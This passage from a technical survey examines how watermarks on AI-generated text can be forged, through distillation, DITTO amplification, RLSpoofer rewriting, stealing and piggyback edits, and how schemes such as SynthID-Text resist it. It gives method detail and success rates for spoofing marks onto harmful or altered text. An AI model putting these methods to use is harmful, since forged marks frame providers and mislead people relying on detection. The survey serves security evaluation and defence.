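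In distillation from probabilities, the student reads ordinary text and learns to match the watermarked probabilities the teacher would give at each position. Its training data therefore includes the watermark's effect on the whole vocabulary at every step. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. It suits a provider who wants to build a mark into an open model, so that users can't avoid it just by changing the software that draws the tokens.

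In distillation from samples, the teacher model generates watermarked text and the student model learns to predict it. A forger needs only the text, and the student's vocabulary can differ from the teacher's.

Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. For distillation from samples, the teacher generated 640,000 texts of 256 tokens each. The table shows the median p-value of new 200-token texts; without a watermark, the median would be 0.5. The green-list results are for δ = 2.

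| Watermark | Context | Teacher | Student, from probabilities | Student, from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | None (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list | One token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list | Two tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson's rule | Two tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson's rule | Three tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
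| Aaronson's rule | Four tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Longer contexts leave fewer examples of each context to learn from, which hampers distillation just as it hampers counting. In the 164 million tokens of samples, each one-token context appears about 5,000 times on average, but each two-token context only 0.16 times. More training helps. When the researchers trained on probabilities for five times as long, the p-value for the two-token green list fell from 0.1 to 0.012. Weak marks are also harder to learn. With δ = 1 and a one-token context, the student trained on samples reached a p-value of only 0.02.

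With a two-token context, Aaronson's rule was much easier to learn than a green list. This is probably because the key, context and probabilities fully determine the word the rule picks, so a recurring context tends to produce the same word. About a third of the three-token sequences in the teacher's texts were repeats. Students also learned the fixed key sequence of Kuditipudi and others. Those trained on samples typically reached the lowest p-value the test could give, 1 in 10,000, even when a text could start at any of 256 places in the sequence.

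A smaller student with a different vocabulary, Pythia 1.4B, learned the one-token green list almost as well, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Mixing texts marked with two different keys weakened learning more. The student learned both marks, but the p-values rose to 0.01 and 0.03.

Gu and colleagues then tried to forge a watermark. The victim was Llama 2-Chat 7B, watermarked with a one-token context and δ = 2, and the student was Alpaca-7B, which complies with most harmful requests. They collected 52,000 answers from the victim, removed refusals by searching for stock phrases, and trained the student on the rest. On 200 toxic questions, the victim gave no harmful answers. The student gave harmful answers to 80% of them before training and 71% after.

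The harmful answers had a median length of 593 tokens and a median p-value of 0.002. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 would therefore flag more than half of them as watermarked, but one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag fewer than half. For 200-token passages the median p-value was 0.04, which is evidence too weak for any careful provider to accept. Further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the mark from students that had learned it from probabilities, so a forger also has to be careful with later training.

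### Amplifying what the student has learned

*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the faint mark by isolating what the student model learned and adding a multiple of it to a model's predictions. To isolate this, the forger fine-tunes an open model, the student, on marked text and keeps a copy from before the training. The forger then runs both versions over the marked text and, at each position, subtracts the original's token scores from the student's.

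The average difference over all positions is a general shift, δ_global. The average over positions that follow a particular token or short sequence p is a local shift, δ_p. Averaging should cancel out what the student learned about particular topics and leave the preferences that recur. To forge a text, the forger writes with the original model and adds this to its scores before the softmax:

α · [ δ_global + Σ w(p) · δ_p ]

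The sum covers the sequences that end the text so far, w(p) gives more weight to sequences that were common in the training text, and α sets the strength.

Suppose training raised the score of "rose" by 0.1 in general and by 0.6 after "river". If w is 1, the shift after "river" is 0.7. At α = 4.5, the forger adds 3.15 to the score, which multiplies the weight of "rose" by about 23. The genuine watermark in these experiments multiplied the weight of green tokens by 20, so the forger can turn a small shift in the student into a mark as strong as the original.

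An and colleagues adapted the extraction step from *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), which looked for ways to remove inherited marks. *Unified Attacks to Large Language Model Watermarks* also combines distillation with a method that contrasts predictions, and uses it both to scrub marks and to forge them.

In DITTO's main tests, Llama 3.2-3B imitated Llama 3.1-8B, and Llama 3.2-1B imitated Llama 3.2-3B. The forger trained on about 10,000 texts and used α = 4.5. The prompts asked for book reports or came from Dolly, an open collection of instructions. The table shows the share of texts that the detector accepted at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

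| Watermark | Victim | Prompts | Unmarked text | Student alone | DITTO | Genuine marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 8B | Book reports | 9% | 34% | 70% | 75% |
| Green list | 8B | Dolly | 14% | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| Green list | 3B | Book reports | 8% | 93% | 99% | 79% |
| Green list | 3B | Dolly | 11% | 44% | 86% | 68% |
| SynthID-Text | 8B | Book reports | 9% | 11% | 13% | Not reported |
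| SynthID-Text | 8B | Dolly | 6% | 43% | 84% | 98% |
| SynthID-Text | 3B | Book reports | 7% | 18% | 6% | Not reported |
| SynthID-Text | 3B | Dolly | 15% | 38% | 87% | 97% |

The detector should have accepted about 1% of the unmarked texts, but it accepted 6% to 15%, so some of the apparent successes are false positives. The researchers also held out only 100 texts for testing. For the 8B green-list victim on Dolly, their main results give 93%, but two more detailed sets of results both give 76%.

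Amplification still helped against green lists, and against the smaller victim it produced a stronger mark than the genuine one. For the larger victim's book reports, raising the strength setting α from 2.5 to 4.5 increased acceptance from 8% to 51% at a nominal rate of 1 in 1,000. Reducing the training texts from 10,000 to 4,000 lowered acceptance from 51% to 41%. The attack also worked to some extent across model families. When the small Llama models imitated GPT-OSS 20B and Phi-4 14B, the detector accepted 43% to 55% of the forgeries at a nominal rate of 1%.

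On the book reports, DITTO's forgeries of SynthID-Text passed about as often as unmarked text. This contradicts An and colleagues' conclusion, based on the Dolly results, that their method can imitate any watermark. SynthID-Text uses a context of four tokens, the length at which Gu and colleagues' student models learned almost nothing of Aaronson's rule. DITTO may have learned phrases specific to Dolly-style answers, but the experiments don't show whether it did.

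The claim that a stronger forgery doesn't read worse is also doubtful. It rests on perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts a text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. DITTO's green-list forgeries scored between 2.4 and 4.2, compared with 3.9 to 6.3 for the genuine marked texts. But repetitive text also has low perplexity, and the published samples are poor. One makes Ishmael the captain of the *Pequod*, and another repeatedly discusses the best time to visit the same beaches. Small models make such mistakes without an attack, but a provider could still cite them when denying that its model wrote the text.

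### Rewarding rewrites that resemble marked text

With the methods above, a forger chooses a prompt but not the exact content of the answer. *RLSpoofer* instead trains a model to rewrite a given text so that it carries the mark. Because the forger can't see the detector, the method treats spoofing as a problem of matching distributions. It makes the rewrites resemble the output of a watermarked model more than ordinary writing. The aim is to maximise the average of

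log [ P_wm(X′ | X) / P_h(X′ | X) ]

while preserving the meaning. X is the original text and X′ the rewrite. P_wm is the probability that a watermarked model would produce this rewrite, and P_h is its probability in ordinary human-like writing.

The forger knows neither probability, but can approximate both with an ordinary open model and pairs of unmarked texts and the victim's marked rewrites of them. For P_h, the open model computes how likely each token is when rewriting the unmarked text. For P_wm, it does the same when rewriting the marked one. Paraphrases reuse many words from their source, so words that the watermark introduced are more likely under P_wm.

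Each token then earns a reward:

r = c · log (P_wm / P_h)

Here c is 1 minus the probability of the most likely token in ordinary writing. If the top token has a probability of 60%, and the model picks another token whose probability is 20% given the unmarked source and 30% given the marked one, the reward is 0.4 × ln(1.5), or about 0.16. If the top token had a probability of 99%, the same ratio would give a reward of only 0.004. This reflects the entropy limit. The researchers prove that as the top token's probability approaches 1, a model that stays close to ordinary writing can shift almost no probability to other tokens. In practice, rewards were small for numerals and larger for adjectives, verbs and adverbs.

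The whole rewrite also earns a reward for preserving the meaning, based on the lower of its similarity to the original and its similarity to the marked version. The model produces 12 rewrites of each text, and reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model also trains directly on the victim's rewrites, which keeps the process stable.

Training takes only 100 pairs of 500-token texts, or about 50,000 tokens of marked text. Ordinary distillation on the same pairs produced almost no successful forgeries. With Qwen3-4B as the attacker, weighting every position equally instead of by the factor c cut success on one green-list scheme from 56.5% to 35.5%.

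*RLSpoofer* describes the attack as needing no access to the detector, and the training itself uses none. But the researchers tuned the balance between the rewards separately for each scheme and model, using 20 further pairs, and their tuning curves show how many rewrites the detector accepted. A forger without a detector would have to guess the right balance.

### What counts as a successful rewrite

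A rewrite counted as successful if the detector accepted it and it scored above 0.7 on P-SP, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The victim was Llama 3.1-8B, and the five attackers were three Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the five. Distillation and DITTO used 10,000 pairs in this comparison.

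| Watermark | Distillation | DITTO | RLSpoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic green list | 36–60% | 1–37% | 52–58% |
| SWEET (marks only high-entropy positions) | 20–50% | 7–43% | 51–55% |
| EWD (gives high-entropy tokens more weight in detection) | 42–56% | 8–56% | 54–57% |
| Unigram (one fixed list) | 14–28% | 0–2% | 50–55% |
| PF (distortion-free) | 6–9% | 4–8% | 29–62% |
| PMark (distortion-free, works on sentence meaning) | 20–23% | 11–18% | 30–36% |

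On the basic green list, RLSpoofer's main advantage is that it needs much less data, and distillation did slightly better with two of the five attackers. DITTO's low rates come largely from the meaning test. With the smallest attacker, 97% of DITTO's forgeries on EWD passed the detector, but only 7.5% also kept the meaning. DITTO was designed to write new text from prompts, so this task was harder than the one in its own evaluation.

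RLSpoofer also changed the meaning of many texts. With Qwen3-4B on EWD, the detector accepted 87% of the rewrites, but only 56.5% also passed the meaning test. That test is lenient, since it passes any rewrite with a similarity above 0.7, and a similarity of 0.7 earned almost the worst possible meaning reward during training. A language model judge gave the EWD rewrites an average of 6.7 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for distillation. Such rewrites might not support an accusation that depends on exact wording.

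The results for distortion-free watermarks are less convincing. On PMark, a fourth method succeeded up to 25% of the time, though it almost always failed against the other schemes, so the detector probably accepts many texts without a real forgery. On PF, Qwen3-4B succeeded about 60% of the time after training on 100 pairs, but only 21% with 50 pairs and 25% with 200.

In this test, PF's preferences depended on sequences of eight tokens, and there are far too many such sequences to learn from 50,000 tokens. A forger trained only on SWEET text passed as PF 47% of the time, although SWEET text contains no information about PF's key. Something other than learned token preferences probably explains part of the PF result. By contrast, the successful transfer between SWEET and EWD is unsurprising, because the researchers gave both schemes the same key and a one-token context.

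### Choosing between the methods

| | Distillation from samples | DITTO | RLSpoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked text | 52,000 answers in the forging test | About 10,000 texts | 100 rewrites, and 20 more for tuning |
| Access | Queries to the victim, and an open model to train | The same, plus the open model's token scores | Rewrites by the victim of supplied texts, an open model's token probabilities, and detector verdicts for tuning |
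| Control over content | The forger chooses the prompt | The forger chooses the prompt and the strength of the mark | The forger supplies the text to rewrite, but its meaning may shift |

None of the three methods needs the key or the victim's token probabilities. A forger who wants to embarrass a provider, and doesn't need a specific harmful text to do it, can use distillation or DITTO, since both let an unrestricted model write the answer. A forger who wants to attribute a particular statement to the provider would do better with RLSpoofer, which rewrites that statement, but would have to check each rewrite because the attack can change its meaning.

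## How often forgeries pass on different zero-bit watermarks

The success rates given so far come from experiments with different thresholds, text lengths and models, so they don't show which watermarks are easiest to forge. Carmona and colleagues compared eight published watermarks and one of their own under the same conditions. Their forger knows how each watermark works but has neither the key nor access to the detector.

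### The same attacks on nine watermarks

The researchers used three attacks. The first counts which words follow each context in 200 marked texts. The second is the stealing attack by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, run on 5,000 to 12,000 texts. The third fine-tunes a copy of the victim model on 10,000 marked texts. The victim models were OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B, and the main prompts came from news articles. They measured how many of 600 forgeries, each 200 tokens long, the detector accepted at a 5% false-positive rate.

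As a control, the counting forger also pushed its text toward a random list of words. Only success beyond the control's shows that the forger learned something about the key. On Unigram, which has one fixed green list, 43% of the control texts passed with OPT-1.3B. This is probably because the forger repeats the words it favours, and a few that happen to be green raise the score throughout the text. The researchers ignore any result whose control passes more than 35% of the time, so Unigram's figure for OPT-1.3B comes from the other two attacks.

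The table gives the rate for the most successful attack on each watermark. The last two columns show how much of the detector's signal the most damaging edit removed.

| Watermark | What selects the favoured words | Forged, OPT-1.3B | Forged, Mistral-7B | Signal lost, OPT-1.3B | Signal lost, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Preceding few tokens | 6% | 9% | 66% | 68% |
| DiPmark | Preceding few tokens | 9% | 8% | 91% | 92% |
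| Green list, four-token context | Preceding four tokens | 5% | 7% | 93% | 80% |
| Green list, one-token context | Preceding token | 94% | 90% | 37% | 41% |
| Unigram | Nothing (one fixed list) | 100% | 100% | 15% | 18% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 87% | 94% | 25% | 22% |
| SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | 96% | 97% | 100% | Not tested |
| k-SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | 97% | 99% | 100% | Not tested |
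| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 56% | 53% | 60% |

DiPmark is one of the schemes whose changes to the probabilities average out to zero across keys. SIR computes its green list from a numerical summary of the meaning of the text so far, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists. With SemStamp and k-SemStamp, the model regenerates each sentence until its meaning falls in a region that the key allows. There are few regions, and a forger can learn which ones tend to follow each other.

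No attack was best in every setting. On the one-token green list with OPT-1.3B, the stealing attack succeeded 94% of the time and the fine-tuned model 57%. On SIR with Mistral-7B, the fine-tuned model succeeded 94% of the time and the stealing attack 59%. A watermark that resists one attack may therefore be vulnerable to another.

### Why a few tokens of context keep forgers near chance

At a false-positive rate of 5%, about 5% of texts pass without any forgery. For the three watermarks at the top of the table, the counting forger's pass rate was within two percentage points of its control's. The forger had learned almost nothing, because sequences of several tokens rarely recur in the text it collected. Results were similar with prompts from books and with a weaker push, where at most 6% of these forgeries passed.

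The two stronger attacks reached 5% to 9% on SynthID-Text and DiPmark. Carmona and colleagues didn't run them on the four-token green list. With 600 texts, chance alone would usually give between 3% and 7%, so the 9% results may mean that the forger's model learned a little of the watermark. It may also just write text that happens to score slightly higher, since the researchers report no control for these attacks. Either way, their conclusion that such watermarks cannot be forged goes further than their data.

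The same property makes these watermarks easy to erase. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* describes this as a trade-off set by context length. Suppose a paraphrase replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. A surviving token counts toward the mark only if its whole context also survives. With one fixed list, 75% of the tokens still count. The share falls to 56% (0.75²) with a one-token context and to 24% (0.75⁵) with a four-token context.

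Carmona and colleagues measure how much of the detector's AUROC above 0.5, the value for guessing, remains after an edit:

retention = (AUROC after − 0.5) / (AUROC before − 0.5)

On OPT-1.3B, SynthID-Text kept 34% of its signal after paraphrasing by a model trained to evade watermarks. If its AUROC was close to 1 before the attack, it fell to about 0.67. Unigram kept 85% under the same attack. SemStamp kept 54% under an ordinary paraphraser, but removing all punctuation erased its signal because the detector could no longer locate sentence boundaries.

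Li and colleagues also found SynthID-Text easy to remove. They asked a language model to reword 200 marked news-style texts from two models. The detector had recognised 192 of the originals, but it failed to recognise 178 of these after rewording. Of those 178, 170 also met the researchers' standard for quality.

### Choosing the green list by grammar

KeyedLex, the new watermark by Carmona and colleagues, is designed to avoid the trade-off by changing the green list only once per sentence. Software labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb, determiner and so on, and calculates the share of each type. It then assigns the sentence to one of four groups of grammatically similar sentences. Each group has its own secret green list, which the model uses for the next sentence. "The old river rose quickly" and "A young man spoke quietly" have the same mix of word types, so a sentence that follows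 either of them gets the same list. Paraphrasing changes words far more often than it changes this mix.

The detector scores each sentence against all four lists, so it doesn't need to identify the right group. A token on a list adds ln(p/γ) to the score for that list, and a token outside it adds ln((1−p)/(1−γ)). Here γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list, and p is the share of green tokens expected in marked text. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.7, a 20-token sentence scores 2.5 for a list that contains 15 of its tokens and −1.7 for a list that contains 10. The detector combines the four scores, giving more weight to the list that the previous sentence's grammar points to. It then discards the 40% of sentences with the lowest combined scores and adds up the rest.

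With OPT-1.3B, the best forger knew the exact grouping of sentences but not the lists, and it succeeded 33% of the time. With Mistral-7B, the fine-tuned model succeeded 56% of the time, the counting attack 24% and the stealing attack 8%. More data didn't help the counting attack, which succeeded 22% of the time with 1,000 texts.

Secret lists explain only part of this resistance. A forger given the true lists still failed 44% of the time on OPT-1.3B, so the detector must be hard to satisfy even for someone who knows which words are green. The forgery rate rose from 30% to 54% when the detector analysed text in blocks of 20 tokens instead of sentences. The detector also misses more genuine watermarked text than some other detectors do. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it recognised 87.5% of KeyedLex's own texts, compared with 100% for SynthID-Text.

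Carmona and colleagues rank KeyedLex first because they score each watermark by its forgery rate or its loss of signal, whichever is worse. KeyedLex scores 53% and 60% on the two models, lower than SynthID-Text's 66% and 68%. But the researchers consider forgery more damaging than signal loss, and a provider worried mainly about false accusations would do better with SynthID-Text, which was forged far less often.

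### SynthID-Text against a forger with more data

A forger with more marked text had somewhat more success against SynthID-Text. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) applied the stealing attack to a copy of the watermark running on Llama 2 7B. As in the original attack, the forger learned from 30,000 answers, and a forgery counted as a success only if it passed the detector at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and GPT-4 rated it acceptable.

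The researchers started with a green-list watermark and added the features of SynthID-Text one at a time:

| Watermark | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Green list, three-token context | 82% |
| With a four-token context | 15% |
| With tournament sampling as well | 9% |
| With caching as well (SynthID-Text) | 4% |

The longer context reduced successful forgeries the most. Tournament sampling also helped. Adding it directly to the three-token green list cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 30%, probably because the attack assumes that the watermark boosts every green token equally, while a tournament boosts tokens by different amounts. Caching switches the watermark off when a context has already occurred in the same answer, so the forger gets less marked text from repeated phrases, which are the easiest to learn.

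With 90,000 answers instead of 30,000, the success rate rose from 4% to 15%. SynthID-Text's optional Bayesian detector, which is trained on a model's marked answers and on human writing, brought the rate back down to 5%. This is apparently because it also detects the victim model's style, and the forger writes with a different model. But such a detector needs training data, and its false-positive rate is harder to guarantee.

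These results are stronger evidence of forgery than the 6% and 9% found by Carmona and colleagues, because 4% is 40 times the chance rate at this threshold, while 9% is less than twice the chance rate at theirs. Without access to the detector, the forger can't tell which texts will pass, but could publish several. If each forgery independently has a 4% chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass 56% of the time, rising to 96% if each has a 15% chance.

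Jovanović and colleagues also showed that SynthID-Text has a consistent preference that can be detected. A statistical test designed for green lists reliably detected the watermark from queries alone, provided the tester estimated the context length correctly. Otherwise, the cache would switch the watermark off. The researchers hadn't adapted their stealing attack to SynthID-Text, and they leave open whether a tailored attack or a much larger collection of text would do better.

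### When the forger can see token scores

Li and colleagues tested forgery only on green-list watermarks, with contexts of one and three tokens and δ = 2. Nearly all forgeries made with De-mark, which has access to the victim's token probabilities, passed the detector at both context lengths. The low forgery rates for longer contexts therefore apply only to forgers who have only samples.

In the same tests, the detector accepted only 0% to 1% of forgeries from the stealing attack, which relies on samples, even with a one-token context. None of the forgeries both passed the detector and met the quality standard. Carmona and colleagues had 90% to 94% success with the same attack on a green-list watermark with a one-token context.

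Their threshold was more lenient, at 5% instead of 1%, but that alone can't explain the gap. In the attack's original tests, most forgeries passed at 0.1%, although those texts were longer and the watermark was stronger, with δ = 4. Li and colleagues adapted the published code and used different helper models and amounts of data for each attack. The near-zero result is probably due more to this set-up than to any strength in the watermark. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence about a watermark's security.

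### Why other studies report success

Some studies conclude that forgers can imitate distortion-free watermarks. Context length explains many of the differences between studies. Gu and colleagues trained models that imitated Aaronson's rule well when it used a two-token context but learned almost nothing when it used four tokens. Reynolds and colleagues attacked a scheme that ignores context and assumed the forger could see token probabilities. Neither result shows that a forger who has only samples can forge a distortion-free mark that uses a four-token context.

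Four studies tested SynthID-Text itself with forgers who had only samples:

| Study | Marked text collected | Unmarked text accepted | Quality test | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmona and colleagues | 200 to 12,000 texts | 5% (target) | No | 5–9% |
| Jovanović and colleagues | 30,000 or 90,000 answers | 0.1% (target) | Yes | 4–15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 texts | 1% (target) | No | At most 13% |
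| An and colleagues (DITTO) | About 10,000 texts | 6–15% (measured) | No | 6–13% for book reports, 84–87% for Dolly prompts |

Most forgeries fail in the first three, and also in DITTO's book reports once we allow for the high rate of false positives there. DITTO's success on Dolly is the exception, and a lenient detector can't explain it, because only 6% to 15% of unmarked texts passed.

DITTO may have learned the stock phrases of Dolly-style answers. Jovanović and colleagues also forged answers to Dolly prompts, but their forger had learned from answers to prompts drawn from general web text. A provider should therefore not assume that a four-token context protects short, formulaic answers as well as it protects news stories.

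RLSpoofer has a success rate of 29% to 62% on PF, another distortion-free scheme. These figures are not directly comparable with the rates in the table, because RLSpoofer's forger rewrites texts it is given and the researchers used detector results to tune the attack.

### The watermarks in use

Large providers now mark their text partly because European law requires it. The Free Press Journal reports that since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output as artificial wherever technically feasible. According to Information Age, very short text is exempt, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the accompanying code of practice. A study published by the European Commission (2026) assesses the reliability of marking techniques, including how hard a mark is to learn and forge.

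Google was the first to use a text watermark at scale. In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced SynthID-Text for answers in the Gemini app and on its website, and Google now marks most of the text its models generate.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a version of the same method for Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the key and a few preceding words determine each choice. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe, and has since extended it to many older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". It gives only innocent reasons, such as a person asking Claude to proofread or translate their own writing, and neither page discusses forgery.

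OpenAI followed in October with textGrain, which it presented in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, and to let API customers anywhere switch the mark on. Both companies restrict their detectors to approved organisations.

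*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes a method that uses the key at each step to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random numbers. The table has one row per block and several columns. The software selects a column, favours blocks with high numbers in it, and draws a token from the chosen block in the usual proportions. If two blocks have probabilities of 60% and 40%, for example, it might use 70% and 30% with one column and 50% and 50% with another, so the average over the two columns is unchanged. The method also limits the key's influence on each choice to a share of the entropy available at that step, so some ordinary randomness remains even when the key and context are fixed.

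This limit might slow a forger, because each sample would show a weaker preference. But it also makes the mark harder for the provider to detect. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector found about 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of marked 400-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words had changed.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, with a fixed number of columns, editing makes textGrain harder to detect than Aaronson's rule. Suppose that, in an edited text of n tokens, the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrinks as n^(−p), and the probability the model gives to tokens other than its top choice shrinks as n^(−q). For long texts, the best possible detector works with Aaronson's rule if 2p + q < 1, but with textGrain only if 2p + 2q < 1. With q = 0.4, p must be below 0.3 for Aaronson's rule and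 below 0.1 for textGrain. These results don't measure how easily someone could forge either mark.

None of the forgery tests above used the watermarks Anthropic and OpenAI deploy. Carmona and colleagues tested SynthID-Text as Google released it because the other two were not public, and Jovanović and colleagues used their own copy of SynthID-Text instead of querying Gemini. The low forgery rates are encouraging for the deployed marks, which also depend on a few preceding tokens, but the context length, the handling of repeated phrases and the detector's threshold could all change those rates. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outside researchers test it.

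Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat, and OpenAI's detector doesn't identify users either. Someone who forged either mark could make a text look as if the company's model had written it, but couldn't use the mark to blame a particular customer.

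## Altering genuine watermarked text or using the detector's answers

A context of several tokens makes green lists hard to learn, but two kinds of forgery don't require learning them. In piggyback spoofing, the forger changes a few words of a genuine marked text to alter its meaning while keeping the mark. In detector-guided spoofing, the forger writes a new text, using the answers from the provider's detector to choose the words. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested both in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*.

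### Changing a few words

Suppose a forger replaces 10 tokens scattered through the earlier example, a 200-token text with 90 green tokens, where γ = 0.25 and z is about 6.5. With a one-token context, each replacement affects its own position and the next one, whose green list depended on the old token. So 20 positions get a new random colour. About 45% of them were green before and 25% will be green afterwards, so the text loses about four green tokens. The new score is (86 − 50) / 6.1, or about 5.9. Chance moves this result by only about half a point, so the altered text will almost certainly pass a threshold of 4.

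The same arithmetic gives the expected results for other context lengths:

| Context | Positions affected by 10 edits | Green tokens left | z after 10 edits | Scattered edits before z falls to about 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed list) | 10 | 88 | 6.2 | 75 |
| One token | 20 | 86 | 5.9 | 37 |
| Four tokens | 50 | 80 | 4.9 | 15 |

A four-token context, which kept most learned forgeries near chance, still leaves room for 15 edits. Reversing a claim may take only one.

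Pang and colleagues automated the attack. They generated texts of up to 200 tokens with Llama-2-7B under a green-list watermark with a one-token context, then asked GPT-4 to make each text inaccurate or reverse its meaning by changing fewer than three words. The z-score stayed above 4 for 94% of the altered texts. The researchers read 100 of them and found that 92 were fluent and made false or opposite claims. In one example, changing the number of Usain Bolt's Olympic gold medals from "eight" to "three" lowered the z-score from 6.15 to 5.58. The attack worked about as well with a four-token context.

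A forger can also add text. If a marked text has l tokens and a score of z, and the forger adds s tokens that are green only by chance, the expected score falls to z · √(l / (l + s)). It stays above a threshold T as long as

s / l ≤ (z² − T²) / T²

With z = 6.5 and T = 4, the limit is 1.64 added tokens per original token, so a forger could add about 328 tokens of someone else's writing to a 200-token answer. Pang and colleagues prove this limit for Unigram, where additions can't change the colour of existing words. The limit also holds almost exactly for other green lists if the forger adds everything in one block, because only the few tokens just after the block get a new context.

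In their tests, Pang and colleagues inserted toxic words at random positions, which disturbs more contexts. On each of three watermarks, they could typically lengthen the text by more than 20% before the mark failed. OpenAI's moderation model typically scored the altered texts above 0.8 for breaking OpenAI's usage policy, compared with about 0.01 for the originals.

Piggybacking takes a single query, but the forger has to start from text the model will write. It therefore works better for making false statements or inserting abuse than for producing a long harmful text on a subject the model refuses to discuss.

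### Why a mark that survives editing invites forgery

Pang and colleagues call a watermark robust if the detector still recognises a marked text, with high probability, after any change of up to a certain number of tokens. This includes changes that alter the meaning, so a provider who makes the mark survive more editing also lets a forger change more words.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an expert study for the European Commission, extends this conclusion to other ways of marking text. It compares watermarks with signed metadata, stored logs and other methods, and finds that none meets all the requirements of the AI Act. Robust marks can be spoofed because someone can edit the text without removing the mark, while marks that resist forgery are easy to remove. For example, nobody can forge digitally signed metadata without the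 signing key, but only richer file formats can hold it, and anyone can strip it out.

Using both methods together doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can delete the metadata and then alter the watermarked text. Puccetti still recommends the combination for general-purpose text generators. The study gives Puccetti's own views, which may differ from the Commission's.

Anthropic warns that people may modify marked text, quote parts of it or combine it with other material after Claude has processed it. A positive result is therefore evidence that Claude processed some of the text, but it can't show that Claude wrote a particular sentence.

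### Tying the mark to the meaning

A provider wants the mark to survive a paraphrase but disappear when someone reverses the text's meaning. An, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a watermark to do this in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They point out that if a forger changes the last word of "K.G. is widely acknowledged as good" to "bad", an ordinary green list can register the change only at that word. Their watermark instead derives one green list from the meaning of the whole text.

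The green list depends on the text's meaning, which isn't settled until the text is written, so the provider generates an unmarked text first. A separate mapping model turns its meaning into a green list, and the language model paraphrases the text while favouring the green tokens. The detector computes a list from the text it receives. If the meaning is the same, this list should be similar to the original one, and the text will contain many green tokens.

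An, Liu and colleagues trained the mapping model on groups of three texts: an original x, a paraphrase x⁺, and a version x⁻ with reversed sentiment or added hate speech. Training minimises

max(0, sim(x, x⁻) − sim(x, x⁺) + α)

where sim measures how similar the mapping model's outputs are for two texts, and α is the gap that the training aims for. Suppose α is 0.5, the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 and the reversed version has 0.6. The loss is then 0.2, and training continues to push the reversed version away until its similarity is at most 0.4. This is contrastive training.

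The same researchers later also trained the mapping model on the detector's results. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, An, Liu and colleagues (2025) mark a text, then separately paraphrase it, reverse its sentiment and insert hate speech. They reward the mapping model when the mark survives the paraphrase and disappears after the other two changes. Because the model could learn to give any hateful text a low score, marked or not, they also penalise it when the scores of unmarked texts move away from a neutral value.

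The table shows the detector's AUROC for texts generated with Llama-3.1-8B. The first figure is for news-style texts and the second for long answers to questions. A provider wants high values in the first two columns and values of 50% or lower in the last two.

| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one-token context | 100%, 100% | 73%, 78% | 99%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
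| Contrastive training | 98%, 99% | 72%, 81% | 35%, 29% | 34%, 30% |
| Reinforcement learning | 97%, 98% | 95%, 100% | 32%, 37% | 1%, 3% |

Both defences work well against these two attacks, but they make detection slightly worse. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC for unaltered texts was 96% to 99% with contrastive training and 95% with reinforcement learning. The provider also has to generate each text twice, and the reinforcement-learning version needs a new mapping model for every language model.

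The tests leave out many of the edits that make piggybacking dangerous, such as changing a medal count or a birth year. These edits don't change the text's sentiment, and the mapping model began as a sentiment classifier. It would probably give the altered text almost the same green list, so the watermark would still be detectable.

### Looking for signs of alteration

With the meaning-based marks, a successful defence makes the altered text look unmarked. In *DualGuard*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) wanted the detector to flag marked text that someone had altered. Their watermark has two sets of word preferences, standard and adversarial, which agree on harmless text and diverge on malicious text. Every 12 tokens, the software compares the two sets and uses the standard one if they are close or the adversarial one if they are far apart.

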